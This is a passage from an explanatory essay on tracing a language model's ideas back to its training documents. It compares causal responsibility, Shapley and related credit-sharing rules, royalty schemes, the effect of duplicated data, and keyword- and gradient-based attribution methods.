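Database researchers met a similar problem when they tried to explain why a query returns a particular answer. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) define a witness as any set of records that is enough to produce an answer. The answer's why-provenance is a family of witnesses, which they reduce to the minimal ones. Suppose a query lists every town where at least two patients have a resistant infection, and one town has three. The town's minimal witnesses are the three possible pairs of patients, and deleting any one record leaves the town on the list. They distinguish why-provenance from where-provenance, which identifies where in the database a value in the answer was copied from.

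Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) applied the Halpern-Pearl approach to databases in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. They count a record as a cause if the answer would depend on it after some set of other records was removed, and they measure its responsibility with Chockler and Halpern's formula. Each of the three patients' records has a responsibility of 1/2, because deleting one record makes the other two necessary. For a common class of queries, a computer can find the causes efficiently, but calculating responsibility is NP-hard for some of these queries, so no efficient general method is known.

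A query is an explicit rule, so researchers can work out from it which sets of records are sufficient. A language model has no such rule, so they have to test each set by training a model on it, or estimate the result. If the documents were known to be interchangeable and training involved no chance, researchers could find the threshold in version A with about ten training runs by repeatedly halving the range. But real documents differ in length, clarity and how directly they state an idea, and 1,000 of them have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

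### Too many causes

Critics can object that this view makes almost every document a cause. Fifty documents about antibiotics would not teach a model English. If a sufficient set has to include everything the model needs to express an idea, it must contain much ordinary text, and a cake recipe could be a necessary element of one such set. The recipe would then be a partial cause of every idea the model expresses in English.

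Halpern raises the related objection that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". If Pamela dies after drinking poisoned tea, it is unclear whether the sufficient set must include the fact that she was not immune to the poison, or that nobody gave her an antidote.

One reply uses Mackie's notion of a causal field. The answer to what causes influenza depends on whether the question is about people in general or only people exposed to the virus. Similarly, an investigator can treat the rest of the training data as background and look for what makes a model trained on it express the idea. Version A fixes the background by stipulating that nothing else in D bears on the idea. In real training data, the boundary is a matter of judgement. A textbook chapter on natural selection could count as background or as one of the texts that imply that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistance.

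The original Halpern-Pearl definition has a more technical version of the same fault. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. Adding a candidate C who receives no votes makes them causes, because if eight of A's voters had defected to C, one of B's voters could have created a tie between A and C by also switching to C. Similarly, a document that mildly disputes an idea could count as a cause of it merely because a harsher attack could have replaced it. The modified definition avoids this because it does not allow the eight imagined defections.

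### No one in particular

Another complaint is that a source should be something one can point to, and 10⁸⁵ equally good sets do not provide that. Chockler and Halpern themselves remark that people would call the cause of an 11–0 victory "diffuse". A defender can reply that the lack of a favoured set reflects the symmetry of the case and is not a failure of the definition. NESS and both Halpern-Pearl definitions still distinguish the 1,000 relevant documents in version A from the unrelated ones, whereas the leave-one-out effect is zero for both groups. This is the strongest reason to prefer these definitions to the removal test, though they are less helpful for deciding which author to thank or pay.

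### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers deny that one cause can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, point out that there are many rival measures of causal contribution. Some compare how necessary each cause was, and others compare how close it came to being sufficient, how close it was in time, or how much energy it transferred. These measures can rank the same causes differently. In their example, one co-author supplies the idea without which there might have been no paper, another spends the most hours on routine tasks, and a third writes most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves gratitude or who should do the revisions, but no single ranking serves every purpose.

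Baron and colleagues therefore recommend dropping degrees of causation and using the underlying quantities directly. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman keeps a limited role for degrees. He compares causing an event to surrounding a tree, which people can only do together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

The figure of 1/951 is still valid if it means only that 950 other documents would have to be removed before this one mattered, which is true whether or not causation comes in degrees. But the criticism does undermine any claim that 1/951 of the idea came from that document. The halving rule uses the same 950 changes but gives a number hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, and nothing about version A makes either formula the correct one.

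### How people assign credit when the outcome is settled

Psychologists have tested whether people withhold credit from contributors who made no difference. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, showed 41 participants the results of 32 teams in an invented sport. Each team's three athletes performed in turn and scored between 0 and 10 points each, and the team qualified if its total was at least 15. When the first two scores had already settled the outcome, participants gave the last athlete less credit for a win or less blame for a loss. But even then, an athlete with a high score received more credit or less blame than one with a low score.

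In a further experiment with 78 participants, the athletes did not know one another's scores. The reduction in credit for settled wins shrank from 2.95 points to 0.40 on a ten-point scale. When all three athletes had identical scores, the last received about as much credit as the others. Whether the athletes competed in turn or at the same time also made no difference. Participants seem to have discounted a performance mainly when the athlete could have known that it no longer mattered. Documents have no knowledge of the rest of the training data, so the same reasoning would give a redundant document almost full credit. Applying judgements about athletes to documents is a large step, though, and participants may partly have been rewarding high scores.

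Other experiments support a graded measure more directly. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) describes an earlier study in which a team could win only if players A, B and at least one of C and D succeeded. Participants held C more responsible for the team's win when D failed than when D also succeeded, which fits Chockler and Halpern's formula. The paper also cites evidence that people expect one contribution to matter less in a larger group, even in tasks designed so that it does not. The intuition that one document among billions cannot be a source may partly reflect the same expectation.

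## The view that credit can be divided among the documents

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a whole, so they cannot serve as shares for dividing a payment among the people who wrote the 1,000 documents in version A. Cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group could divide what they produce together, has a standard method for calculating such shares, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Each contributor's share is the effect it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

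### The Shapley value

Treat the rest of the training data as background, and suppose that developers add n documents to it one at a time, in random order. After each addition, they train a new model and measure v, its tendency to express the idea. The Shapley value of document i is the average rise in v when i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of documents that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the documents in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

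The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use to argue for it as a way of dividing royalties:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two contributors that add the same amount to every set receive the same credit.
- Null player: a contributor that adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
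- Linearity: if v is the sum of two measures, such as scores on two questions, each contributor's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

In version A, v jumps from 0 to 1 when the 50th document arrives. Each of the 1,000 documents is equally likely to be the 50th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/1,000. In version B, the documents share a total effect of 0.99995 equally, so each again has a value of almost exactly 1/1,000. The leave-one-out effects were 0 in version A and less than one in two million in version B.

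The main argument for the Shapley value is that it still gives credit to contributors whose data is redundant. Wang and colleagues point out that a royalty based on leave-one-out effects could pay nothing to two copyright owners with nearly identical data, even if the model depends heavily on that data. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) make the same objection in *A Marketplace for Data*, which proposes a design for an online market in training data. Two sellers with identical data each get 0 under the leave-one-out rule and 1/2 under the Shapley value.

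Since 2019, when Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley, researchers have applied the method to single training examples, usually with a model's prediction accuracy as v. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the documents, which takes too much computation, so researchers sample random orders instead. If a document's share is 1/1,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that share takes about 100,000 orders. In version A, about ten training runs per order are enough to find the document that changes the result, for a total of about a million runs.

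Estimates can also break the symmetry that the formula guarantees. *SCARV* (2026) reports that copies and paraphrases of the same text can receive noticeably different scores when only the random seed of the training run changes. In one test on pairs of sentences, rankings of the training examples from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.33, and taking the median over five seeds raised it to 0.63. Those rankings used the model's loss on each example, a much simpler measure than a Shapley value, but Shapley estimates also depend on models trained with random seeds.

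### A value that depends on what else is present

The result for version A does not depend on the threshold of 50. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) derive a general version for a training set with several themes, which they call modes. Each theme has m interchangeable documents. Any one of them is enough to cover the theme, and covering it is worth ρ to the model.

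Removing one document from the full dataset leaves m − 1 others on its theme. If m is at least 2, the theme is still covered, so every leave-one-out value is 0. For the Shapley value, suppose the documents arrive in random order. A document adds ρ if it is the first of its theme, and otherwise it adds nothing. Each of the m documents is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of ρ/m. The Shapley value is still ρ/m if a theme needs t documents instead of one, because each document is equally likely to be the t-th.

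This generality is also a weakness, because an author can't tell from the Shapley value whether the model could have done without their document. Each of the 1,000 documents would have a value of 1/1,000 whether the idea in version A needed all of them or any one was enough. The leave-one-out effect distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 when all the documents are needed and 0 when any one is enough.

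Bai and Zhi conclude that a document's value depends on what else is in the set. In their model, a document adds ρ to a set that does not yet cover its theme and 0 to a set that does. The Shapley value averages these contributions to ρ/m, which usually equals neither of them. In a simulation where they added examples to randomly chosen sets, 40% of the additions brought a large gain and 57% brought almost none.

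Choosing training data by Shapley value shows what the average leaves out. In the simulation, a developer can choose only ten examples and needs to cover ten classes. Picking the ten with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average and gave a test accuracy of 0.615. A method that reassessed the remaining examples after each choice covered 9.7 classes and reached 0.895. The examples with high values were often useful for the same reason, so choosing one made the others less useful.

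A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to divide credit for a finished model, not to choose data for the next one. Bai and Zhi's results also suggest that part of the problem lay in how they used the scores. On real images with ten classes, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values gave a test accuracy of 0.433. Taking the best-scoring example from each class instead raised this to 0.682, although the method that reassessed the examples reached 0.779. The scores were more useful once someone had specified which examples could replace one another, but this is hard to specify for ideas.

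### How much weight each set gets

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set, so a document's average contribution to sets of 10 others counts as much as its average contribution to sets of 900. Other rules, called semivalues, keep symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition but weight the sizes differently. None of them satisfies efficiency, so their credits need not add up to the total.

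*Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, because rules without it can identify poor training examples equally well. Without efficiency, however, the remaining conditions no longer determine the weights. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) also describes efficiency's relevance as debated. Dropping efficiency is reasonable if the aim is to find bad data, but efficiency matters more when the credits are supposed to be shares of a total.

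The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, gives equal weight to every set instead of every size. This is equivalent to including each other document with a probability of 1/2. Most sets drawn from 999 documents have close to 500 members, so sets of about that size get almost all the weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) recommends the Banzhaf value because it is the semivalue most robust to the noise that randomness in training adds to v.

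In version A, though, a document changes the result only when exactly 49 of the others are present. A random half of the documents almost never contains so few. Each document's Banzhaf value is therefore about 10⁻²¹⁷, too small to distinguish from zero in any experiment.

The outcome is very different if developers sample 5% of the documents. Such a sample contains 50 of the 1,000 on average, so a given document has about a 6% chance of being decisive. The table compares the credit each document receives under these rules.

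| Rule | Version A (threshold of 50) | Version B (diminishing returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.00000046 |
| Banzhaf (50% sampling) | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0.000068 |
| 10% sampling | 0.0000000016 | 0.0037 |
| 5% sampling | 0.058 | 0.0061 |
| Shapley | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With 5% sampling, the credits in version A add up to about 58, although the whole effect is 1. They measure how steeply v rises near the threshold, not each document's share of the result.

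Rescaling would turn every non-zero entry in the table into 1/1,000, because the documents are interchangeable. Rescaling doesn't help when documents differ. If one theme in Bai and Zhi's model is worth 1 and has one document, and another is worth 6 and has four, the single document is worth 1 under all three standard rules. Each of the four is worth 1.5 (6/4) under Shapley, 0.75 (6/8) under Banzhaf, and 0 under leave-one-out. The choice of weights therefore determines which document ranks higher, as well as how large the numbers are.

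Sampling rates matter in practice because of a method called datamodeling. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train many models on random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and record how each model responds to one fixed input. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the response based on which examples were in the subset. Each example's weight in the formula measures its influence on that response.

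Ilyas and colleagues did this for two collections of images. For one collection, they trained 1.5 million models on samples of 10% of the images. They also used samples of 20%, 50% and 75%. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average responses of models trained on new subsets of the same size.

When the subsets are random, the best-fitting weight for a document in version A is approximately its chance of being decisive, so the entries for 5% and 10% sampling are also datamodel weights. Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty that sets small weights to zero. At 10% sampling, it would probably set the weights of all 1,000 documents to zero, while at 5% they could all keep substantial weights. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that lower sampling rates reveal effects that depend on larger groups of examples.

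The sampling rate is therefore useful as well as troublesome. If the weights in version A were large at 5% but negligible at 1% and 10%, a researcher could infer that the model needs about 50 of the documents. Comparing the weights at several rates would show where the threshold lies, which neither a leave-one-out effect nor a Shapley value does.

### Documents or publishers

Credit also depends on whom the calculation treats as a contributor. Suppose that publisher P owns 900 of the 1,000 documents and publisher Q owns the other 100. If the documents are the contributors, P's add up to 90% of the credit and Q's to 10%, whatever the threshold. If the publishers are the contributors, there are only two orders in which they can join, and the division varies with the threshold:

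| Documents needed | P and Q, crediting documents | P and Q, crediting publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| 200 | 90% and 10% | 100% and 0% |
| 950 | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |

When 50 documents are enough, either publisher could supply the idea alone, so whichever joins first gets the credit. When 200 are needed, only P has enough. Q adds nothing whether it joins before or after P, so it gets no credit. When 950 are needed, neither publisher has enough alone, so whichever joins second completes the set and gets the credit. In version B, crediting publishers gives P about 68% and Q about 32%.

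The arithmetic is correct in all of these answers. Crediting documents rewards volume, while crediting publishers rewards what each could achieve or block as a unit. Crediting publishers seems more suitable for licensing if each publisher grants or refuses permission for its whole catalogue. That reason doesn't apply to a reader who only wants to know where the idea came from.

Publishers could also exploit the difference. If 50 documents are enough and P splits into nine imprints with 100 documents each, there are ten equal contributors. P's imprints together receive 90% of the credit, up from 50%, although the training data has not changed.

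In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value that takes both levels into account. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders of arrival, but it includes only those in which each group's members arrive together. In this example, either all of P's documents come before all of Q's or the reverse. The credits within each group then add up to what the group would receive as a single contributor.

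With a threshold of 50, P and Q each receive half the credit, so each of P's 900 documents receives about 0.00056 and each of Q's 100 documents receives 0.005. With a threshold of 200, each of P's documents receives about 0.0011 and Q's receive nothing.

The Owen value makes the two levels consistent by adopting the answer for publishers. But it gives up part of the symmetry that made the Shapley value attractive, since one of two interchangeable documents can receive nine times as much credit as the other because of who owns them. Somebody still has to choose how to group the documents, which could plausibly be by author, publisher or parent company.

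### Copying

If documents are the contributors, a publisher can increase its share by reposting what it already has. Suppose Q uploads a second copy of each of its 100 documents and every copy counts as a document. Q then holds 200 of the 1,100 documents, and its share rises from 10% to 18%. With eight extra copies of each, it would match P. If P did the same, the shares would return to where they started and the training data would fill with duplicates.

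Agarwal and colleagues show the same problem with their two identical sellers. When the first seller offers a second copy of its data, the Shapley value divides the payment among three identical items, so this seller's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the buyer's predictions are no better.

Their remedy is to reduce each item's Shapley value according to how much it resembles the others:

adjusted credit of i = φᵢ · exp(−λ · Σⱼ similarity(i, j))

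The sum is over all the other items, similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each of the two identical sellers initially receives about 0.18. If the first seller copies its data, its two items together receive about 0.09, so it no longer gains by copying.

The adjustment keeps symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition, at least approximately, but gives up efficiency. In the example, the two sellers together receive 0.37 instead of 1 before the copying, and 0.14 after it. The honest seller also loses, falling from 0.18 to 0.05.

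Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss of this type is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous. The market has no way to distinguish three identical items from three sellers from three identical items from two sellers, one of whom has copied their own item. If it treats identical items equally and pays out everything, each item earns a third of the total, so the copier collects two-thirds.

They also derive a condition that any penalty based on total similarity must meet to prevent gains from copying. When c copies of an item are added, the credit per item must fall to at most 1/(c + 1) of its former level. This implies that the penalty must at least halve an item's credit for each further item identical to it. In version A, if all 1,000 documents are treated as fully similar, such a penalty reduces each credit from 1/1,000 to less than 10⁻³⁰³. The rule meant to stop cheating therefore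 brings back the near-zero credits that the Shapley value was supposed to fix.

The result would be less extreme if the similarity measure compared wording, because independent rewordings would then count as less similar. But a dishonest publisher could also reword its copies. A measure that compared ideas instead would detect those copies, but it would also penalise every author who had reached the same idea independently.

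Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, use the weights to protect against copying instead. They assume diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. Under these assumptions, copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches what the contributor could achieve alone, because one of its copies will probably come first in a random ordering.

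In one of their examples with three contributors, one contributor adds 3 on its own, 2 when one other is present and 1 when both are. Its Shapley value is 2, and copying its data once raises its total to 7/3. Its Banzhaf value is also 2, but one copy leaves the total unchanged, and further copies reduce it towards zero. The leave-one-out rule doesn't reward copying either, but this is unhelpful because it gives copied data no credit at all, since removing one copy makes no difference while another remains.

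Han and colleagues also construct a Robust Shapley value, which limits the weight of sets containing fewer than about half of all contributors. A document with many substitutes is most likely to matter in these smaller sets. The Robust Shapley value meets the other three conditions, but its credits can add up to less than the total. In version B, its credits would add up to less than 1% of the effect of the 1,000 documents, compared with about 7% for the Banzhaf value.

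Their guarantees do not cover version A, where the first 49 documents add nothing and the 50th adds everything. Even with diminishing returns, copies in a language model's training data may still add something, since repetition can help a model learn a text. Han and colleagues do allow for slightly altered copies. The extra gain from altering them is at most the number of items multiplied by the most that one altered copy can add to a set that already contains another.

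### Paying for training data

Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value to set royalties. For a text or image x that a user generates, they define the value v(S) of a set S of data owners as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on only those owners' data would have produced x. They calculate each owner's Shapley value from v, set negative values to zero, and divide the royalties in proportion to the results. The developer may keep part of the revenue.

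A test of the method on language used a model with 410 million parameters, trained first on general web text and then on different combinations of five collections, each treated as if it had its own owner. For a passage in the style of a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts received the highest value. Full medical articles also scored highly, Wikipedia had a small positive value, and proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one. The method can therefore give credit to overlapping sources instead of valuing them all at zero.

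In tests with images, the owners were four brands, and the model generated logos for other companies, such as Coca-Cola. The royalty shares came out almost equal, which Wang and colleagues regard as sensible because none of the four had a special claim. However, the shares don't show how much the owners contributed in total, so four owners who contributed almost nothing would still divide the payment between them.

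Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency condition loses its meaning once they convert the values to ratios, and suggest that other semivalues might be suitable. They also acknowledge that owners could manipulate the scheme by copying, merging or splitting their data. They expect it to work best with a few owners who each noticeably affect the model, because the shares of very small sources would be tiny and noisy. An idea found in thousands of documents by different authors is nearly the opposite case. The scheme also measures the probability of one exact output, so an author who stated the same idea in different words may receive little.

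Other researchers try to avoid training a model for each combination of owners. In-Run Data Shapley calculates contributions during a single training run. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) requires no further training of image generators whose prompts identify the contributors, for example by an artist's name. To estimate what a generator trained on a few artists would produce, the researchers give the existing generator only the prompts associated with those artists. They score the resulting images for properties such as quality or diversity, fit a simpler model to the scores, and calculate Shapley values from that model.

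This method relies on the assumption that the existing generator responds to an artist's prompts much as one trained only on the selected artists would. Lu and colleagues prove that the error is small if the assumption holds, and report that their method predicts the behaviour of generators better than earlier methods. But redundancy could hide a contributor's role. If the existing generator learned part of one artist's style from other artists, it still has that knowledge when it stands in for a generator trained without those other artists. The method also needs labels that connect contributors to prompts, and documents that share an idea rarely have such labels.

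Shapley shares need not match what a market would pay. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a platform that buys personal data from users who would prefer to keep it private. In the simplest example there are two users, and each one's data reveals almost everything about the other. Once the first user sells, the second has almost no privacy left to protect and will accept a price near zero. The same is true of the first user if the second sells, so the platform can buy both sets of data for almost nothing, even if both users value their privacy highly.

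Their model concerns privacy, so it does not apply directly to published text. For documents, the pressure would come from the buyer, who has little reason to pay for another statement of an idea already in the rest of the data. In version B, a developer who already had 999 of the documents would gain less than one two-millionth of the total effect from the last one. If every author sold for the value of that gain, all 1,000 documents would cost about 0.05% of what their joint effect is worth to the developer. Authors who negotiated as a group could demand up to the full value, because the developer could not replace all the documents at once.

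## The view that the source is a document that states the idea

Each view so far defines a source by how a model would change if its training data changed. Many people who ask where an idea came from just want a text that states it, so that they can read it and judge for themselves. On this view, the source is a supporting document: a training document that states or entails the idea, whether or not the model depends on that document.

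In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that many users need documents that support a model's output as well as documents that influenced it. For example, a lawyer who drafts a document with a language model needs supporting texts to check that the draft follows local law, but may also want to know which training documents the model borrowed from. In their framework, the user of the method chooses a collection of documents and a cutoff score, and the sources of a statement are all the documents in the collection that reach the cutoff. If the score measures whether a document entails the statement, the sources are supporting documents.

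Redundancy is not a problem for this definition. In version A, all 1,000 documents are sources, and they remain sources when the developers add more. Identifying them doesn't require training a second model. But the definition can return an enormous number of sources, and it doesn't rank them. Worledge and colleagues therefore allow users to add a relevance function that ranks some sources above others, so a lawyer could list statutes before blog posts.

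They also acknowledge that supporting texts do little to explain why a model produced an output. A fact-checker could equally well use a library book that the model never trained on. Limiting the search to training data makes sense mainly if the supporting documents contributed to the output.

### Searching for matching words

The Allen Institute for AI runs a public tool that searches the complete training data of its OLMo models. For one of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how the tool processes a response:

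1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and would no longer match if it were any longer.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents containing the rarer words of a query.

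The search takes about 4.5 seconds. It uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a computer can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

If more than ten documents contain a stretch of text, the tool picks ten at random, so the ones it displays are no more likely to be the source than the ones it leaves out. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. For example, a document can repeat a claim word for word in order to refute it.

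Rewording also makes this type of search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method.

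*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to find training text that matched a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. Some imbalance is to be expected, because the decision is probably the shortest part of each answer. Even so, the search found little text that matched the decision, which is the part a reader would most want to trace.

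### Searching for the same meaning

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) studies how to search a collection of documents and return a short list of those that probably support a model's answer. The search has to recognise support even when a document and the answer use different words. To know which documents are correct, Li and colleagues built a test called FakeWiki from 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist.

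Each article has several related documents. Some restate its facts in other words, and others put the facts needed for the test questions into a new context. Both types count as correct results. "Anti-documents" keep the topic, names and style of the original but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions, so a search that responds only to resemblance would wrongly return them. Li and colleagues trained nine language models further on FakeWiki text, asked them about the articles, and ran each search on their answers.

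On average, the best of 11 standard searches placed a correct document in the top ten for 37% of the answers. Li and colleagues also trained a ranking model to score answers as close to their supporting documents and far from the anti-documents, and it did so for 52%. The trained model succeeded for 77% of plain questions but only 18% of those phrased indirectly. Finding support by meaning is therefore still difficult, even in a collection much smaller than real training data.

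A search passes this test if any correct version of the article appears in the top ten, so additional rewordings can only help. For an idea that 1,000 documents state equally well, any ten of them would be a perfect result. That is enough for a reader who wants to check the claim, but an author who hopes for acknowledgement could miss out, because a fixed ranking might favour the same ten documents every time. Li and colleagues present their method as an aid to human auditors and say that a high rank is not a definitive claim about what caused the output.

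### Support and influence

Experiments can test whether supporting documents are also the influential ones. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages. They searched all the passages for sources of 5,415 facts, using BM25 and TrackStar, their own gradient-based method.

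They measured support by whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages entailed the fact. To measure influence, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a retrieved passage, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The results for the largest model were:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
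|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was better at finding support, and the gradient method was better at finding influence. The same was true for a separate collection of Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. One more training step on a correctly labelled sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence selected by TrackStar. Dai and Gifford's finding that a model can still generate an image after its closest match is removed from the training data is consistent with these results.

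Many of the influential passages that don't state the fact are still recognisably related to it. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top-ranked passage explains how Gerlaw City was named after Robert Gerlaw. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top-ranked passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen a model's general expectations about names and types of relation. Other results are noise, such as a podcast about comics that TrackStar ranked first for the city where Cadillac began.

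As the models grew and trained for longer, more of the passages TrackStar selected stated the facts in question. Larger models may therefore learn facts more from the passages that state them, although a clear gap remained at 8 billion parameters.

Redundancy makes the measure of influence harder to interpret, because the additional training step comes after the model has trained on every passage twice. In version B, for example, the first document adds far more than the last, which adds almost nothing. A small rise at the end of training therefore does not show that a supporting passage had little effect earlier. Chang and colleagues suspect something similar for the most common facts, where the share of supporting passages among those TrackStar retrieves drops. Models may learn these facts early, which would leave only small gradients at the end.

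### Low scores that come from the estimator

A gradient method can miss a supporting document because the document had no influence, or because the method failed to detect its influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to separate these possibilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned the answers only from the documents they supplied.

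The main experiment used 50 facts, each stating that an invented function always returns one particular invented value. Another language model wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in forms such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions used a phrasing found in none of these documents. With five or more documents per fact, the fine-tuned model answered every question correctly.

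If a fact has N documents, recall is the share of those documents that the method ranks in its top N. This is stricter than the FakeWiki test, where one correct document is enough. The two main gradient methods are TRAK, which compresses each document's gradient into a shorter list of numbers before comparing documents, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in the influence function.

| Documents per fact | TRAK, 4,000 numbers | TRAK, 126,976 numbers | EK-FAC | EK-FAC after repair | BM25 |
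|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, standard TRAK's score falls from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25's score stays perfect because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the documents. Real rewordings of an idea may not share such a name. Part of the decline may be due to less training on each document rather than redundancy, because Yu and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly constant. The model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50.

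They trace much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Writing w for this alternative, the ordinary loss equals log(1 + e^w), which changes at a rate of 1 − p as w changes. The two gradients are therefore related as follows:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the ordinary one is 1 − p times as large. That makes it half as large at p = 0.5 and a thousandth as large at p = 0.999. The influence function's known penalty on well-predicted text is therefore largest for the tokens that state a fact the model has learned. The score then depends mostly on a couple of hundred other tokens that have little to do with the fact.

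In their repair, Yu and colleagues calculate the gradients from the log-odds and score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. They tested both changes on a simple method that compares gradients without using the Hessian, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys that imitate the test questions. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top tokens, 0.35 with only the log-odds, and 1.00 with both. On a harder task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, the repair raised EK-FAC's average recall only from 0.19 to 0.55.

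Standard TRAK compresses the whole document at once, so it cannot score tokens separately. Even with the log-odds, its recall was still 0.07 at 50 documents per fact. Compressing less raised recall to 0.51.

None of these changes altered the model or its training data, so each document's true effect stayed the same while its score changed. At least some low scores under redundancy are estimator errors, so an auditor can't treat a low score there as proof that a document had no effect.

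Good recall does not prove that single documents mattered. Yu and colleagues did not retrain the model without each document, and with 50 documents per fact, the true leave-one-out effects may well be close to zero. The factor of 1 − p partly reflects this, because more training on a token that the model already predicts well changes very little. Removing the factor makes it easier to find the documents that teach a fact, but may make it harder to predict the effect of leaving one out.

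Yu and colleagues did retrain a model without large groups of training examples. They used FTRACE-TREX, a collection of sentences labeled with the facts they state, which *TRAK* (2023) had used to trace facts that a model answers correctly only after fine-tuning. For 50 such facts, Yu and colleagues removed the 11,522 examples, out of about 1.56 million, that each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned a smaller model again from eight random seeds. Without any removals, its accuracy on these facts was about 86%.

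Removing the examples chosen by standard TRAK lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 40 when TRAK used the log-odds. For EK-FAC, using the log-odds increased the drop from 30 to 44 points. Using the log-odds therefore identified examples that together affected accuracy but that the original scores had ranked too low.

However, removing all 11,522 examples labelled as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The labels were assigned automatically, so some unlabelled sentences may state or imply the same facts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the examples that affect the model's answers are largely not the labelled ones. Some seem to teach the usual pattern of answers to a type of question, because removing the examples chosen with the log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points. These results are a problem for anyone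 who treats supporting documents as the origin of an idea, but not for someone who only wants to check whether the idea is true.

### Ideas that no document states

A model can also express ideas that no document supports, some of which are mistakes. The largest model trained by Chang and colleagues answered 1,592 of their questions incorrectly, and TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were not really wrong, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. The rest often looked like guesses from partial information.

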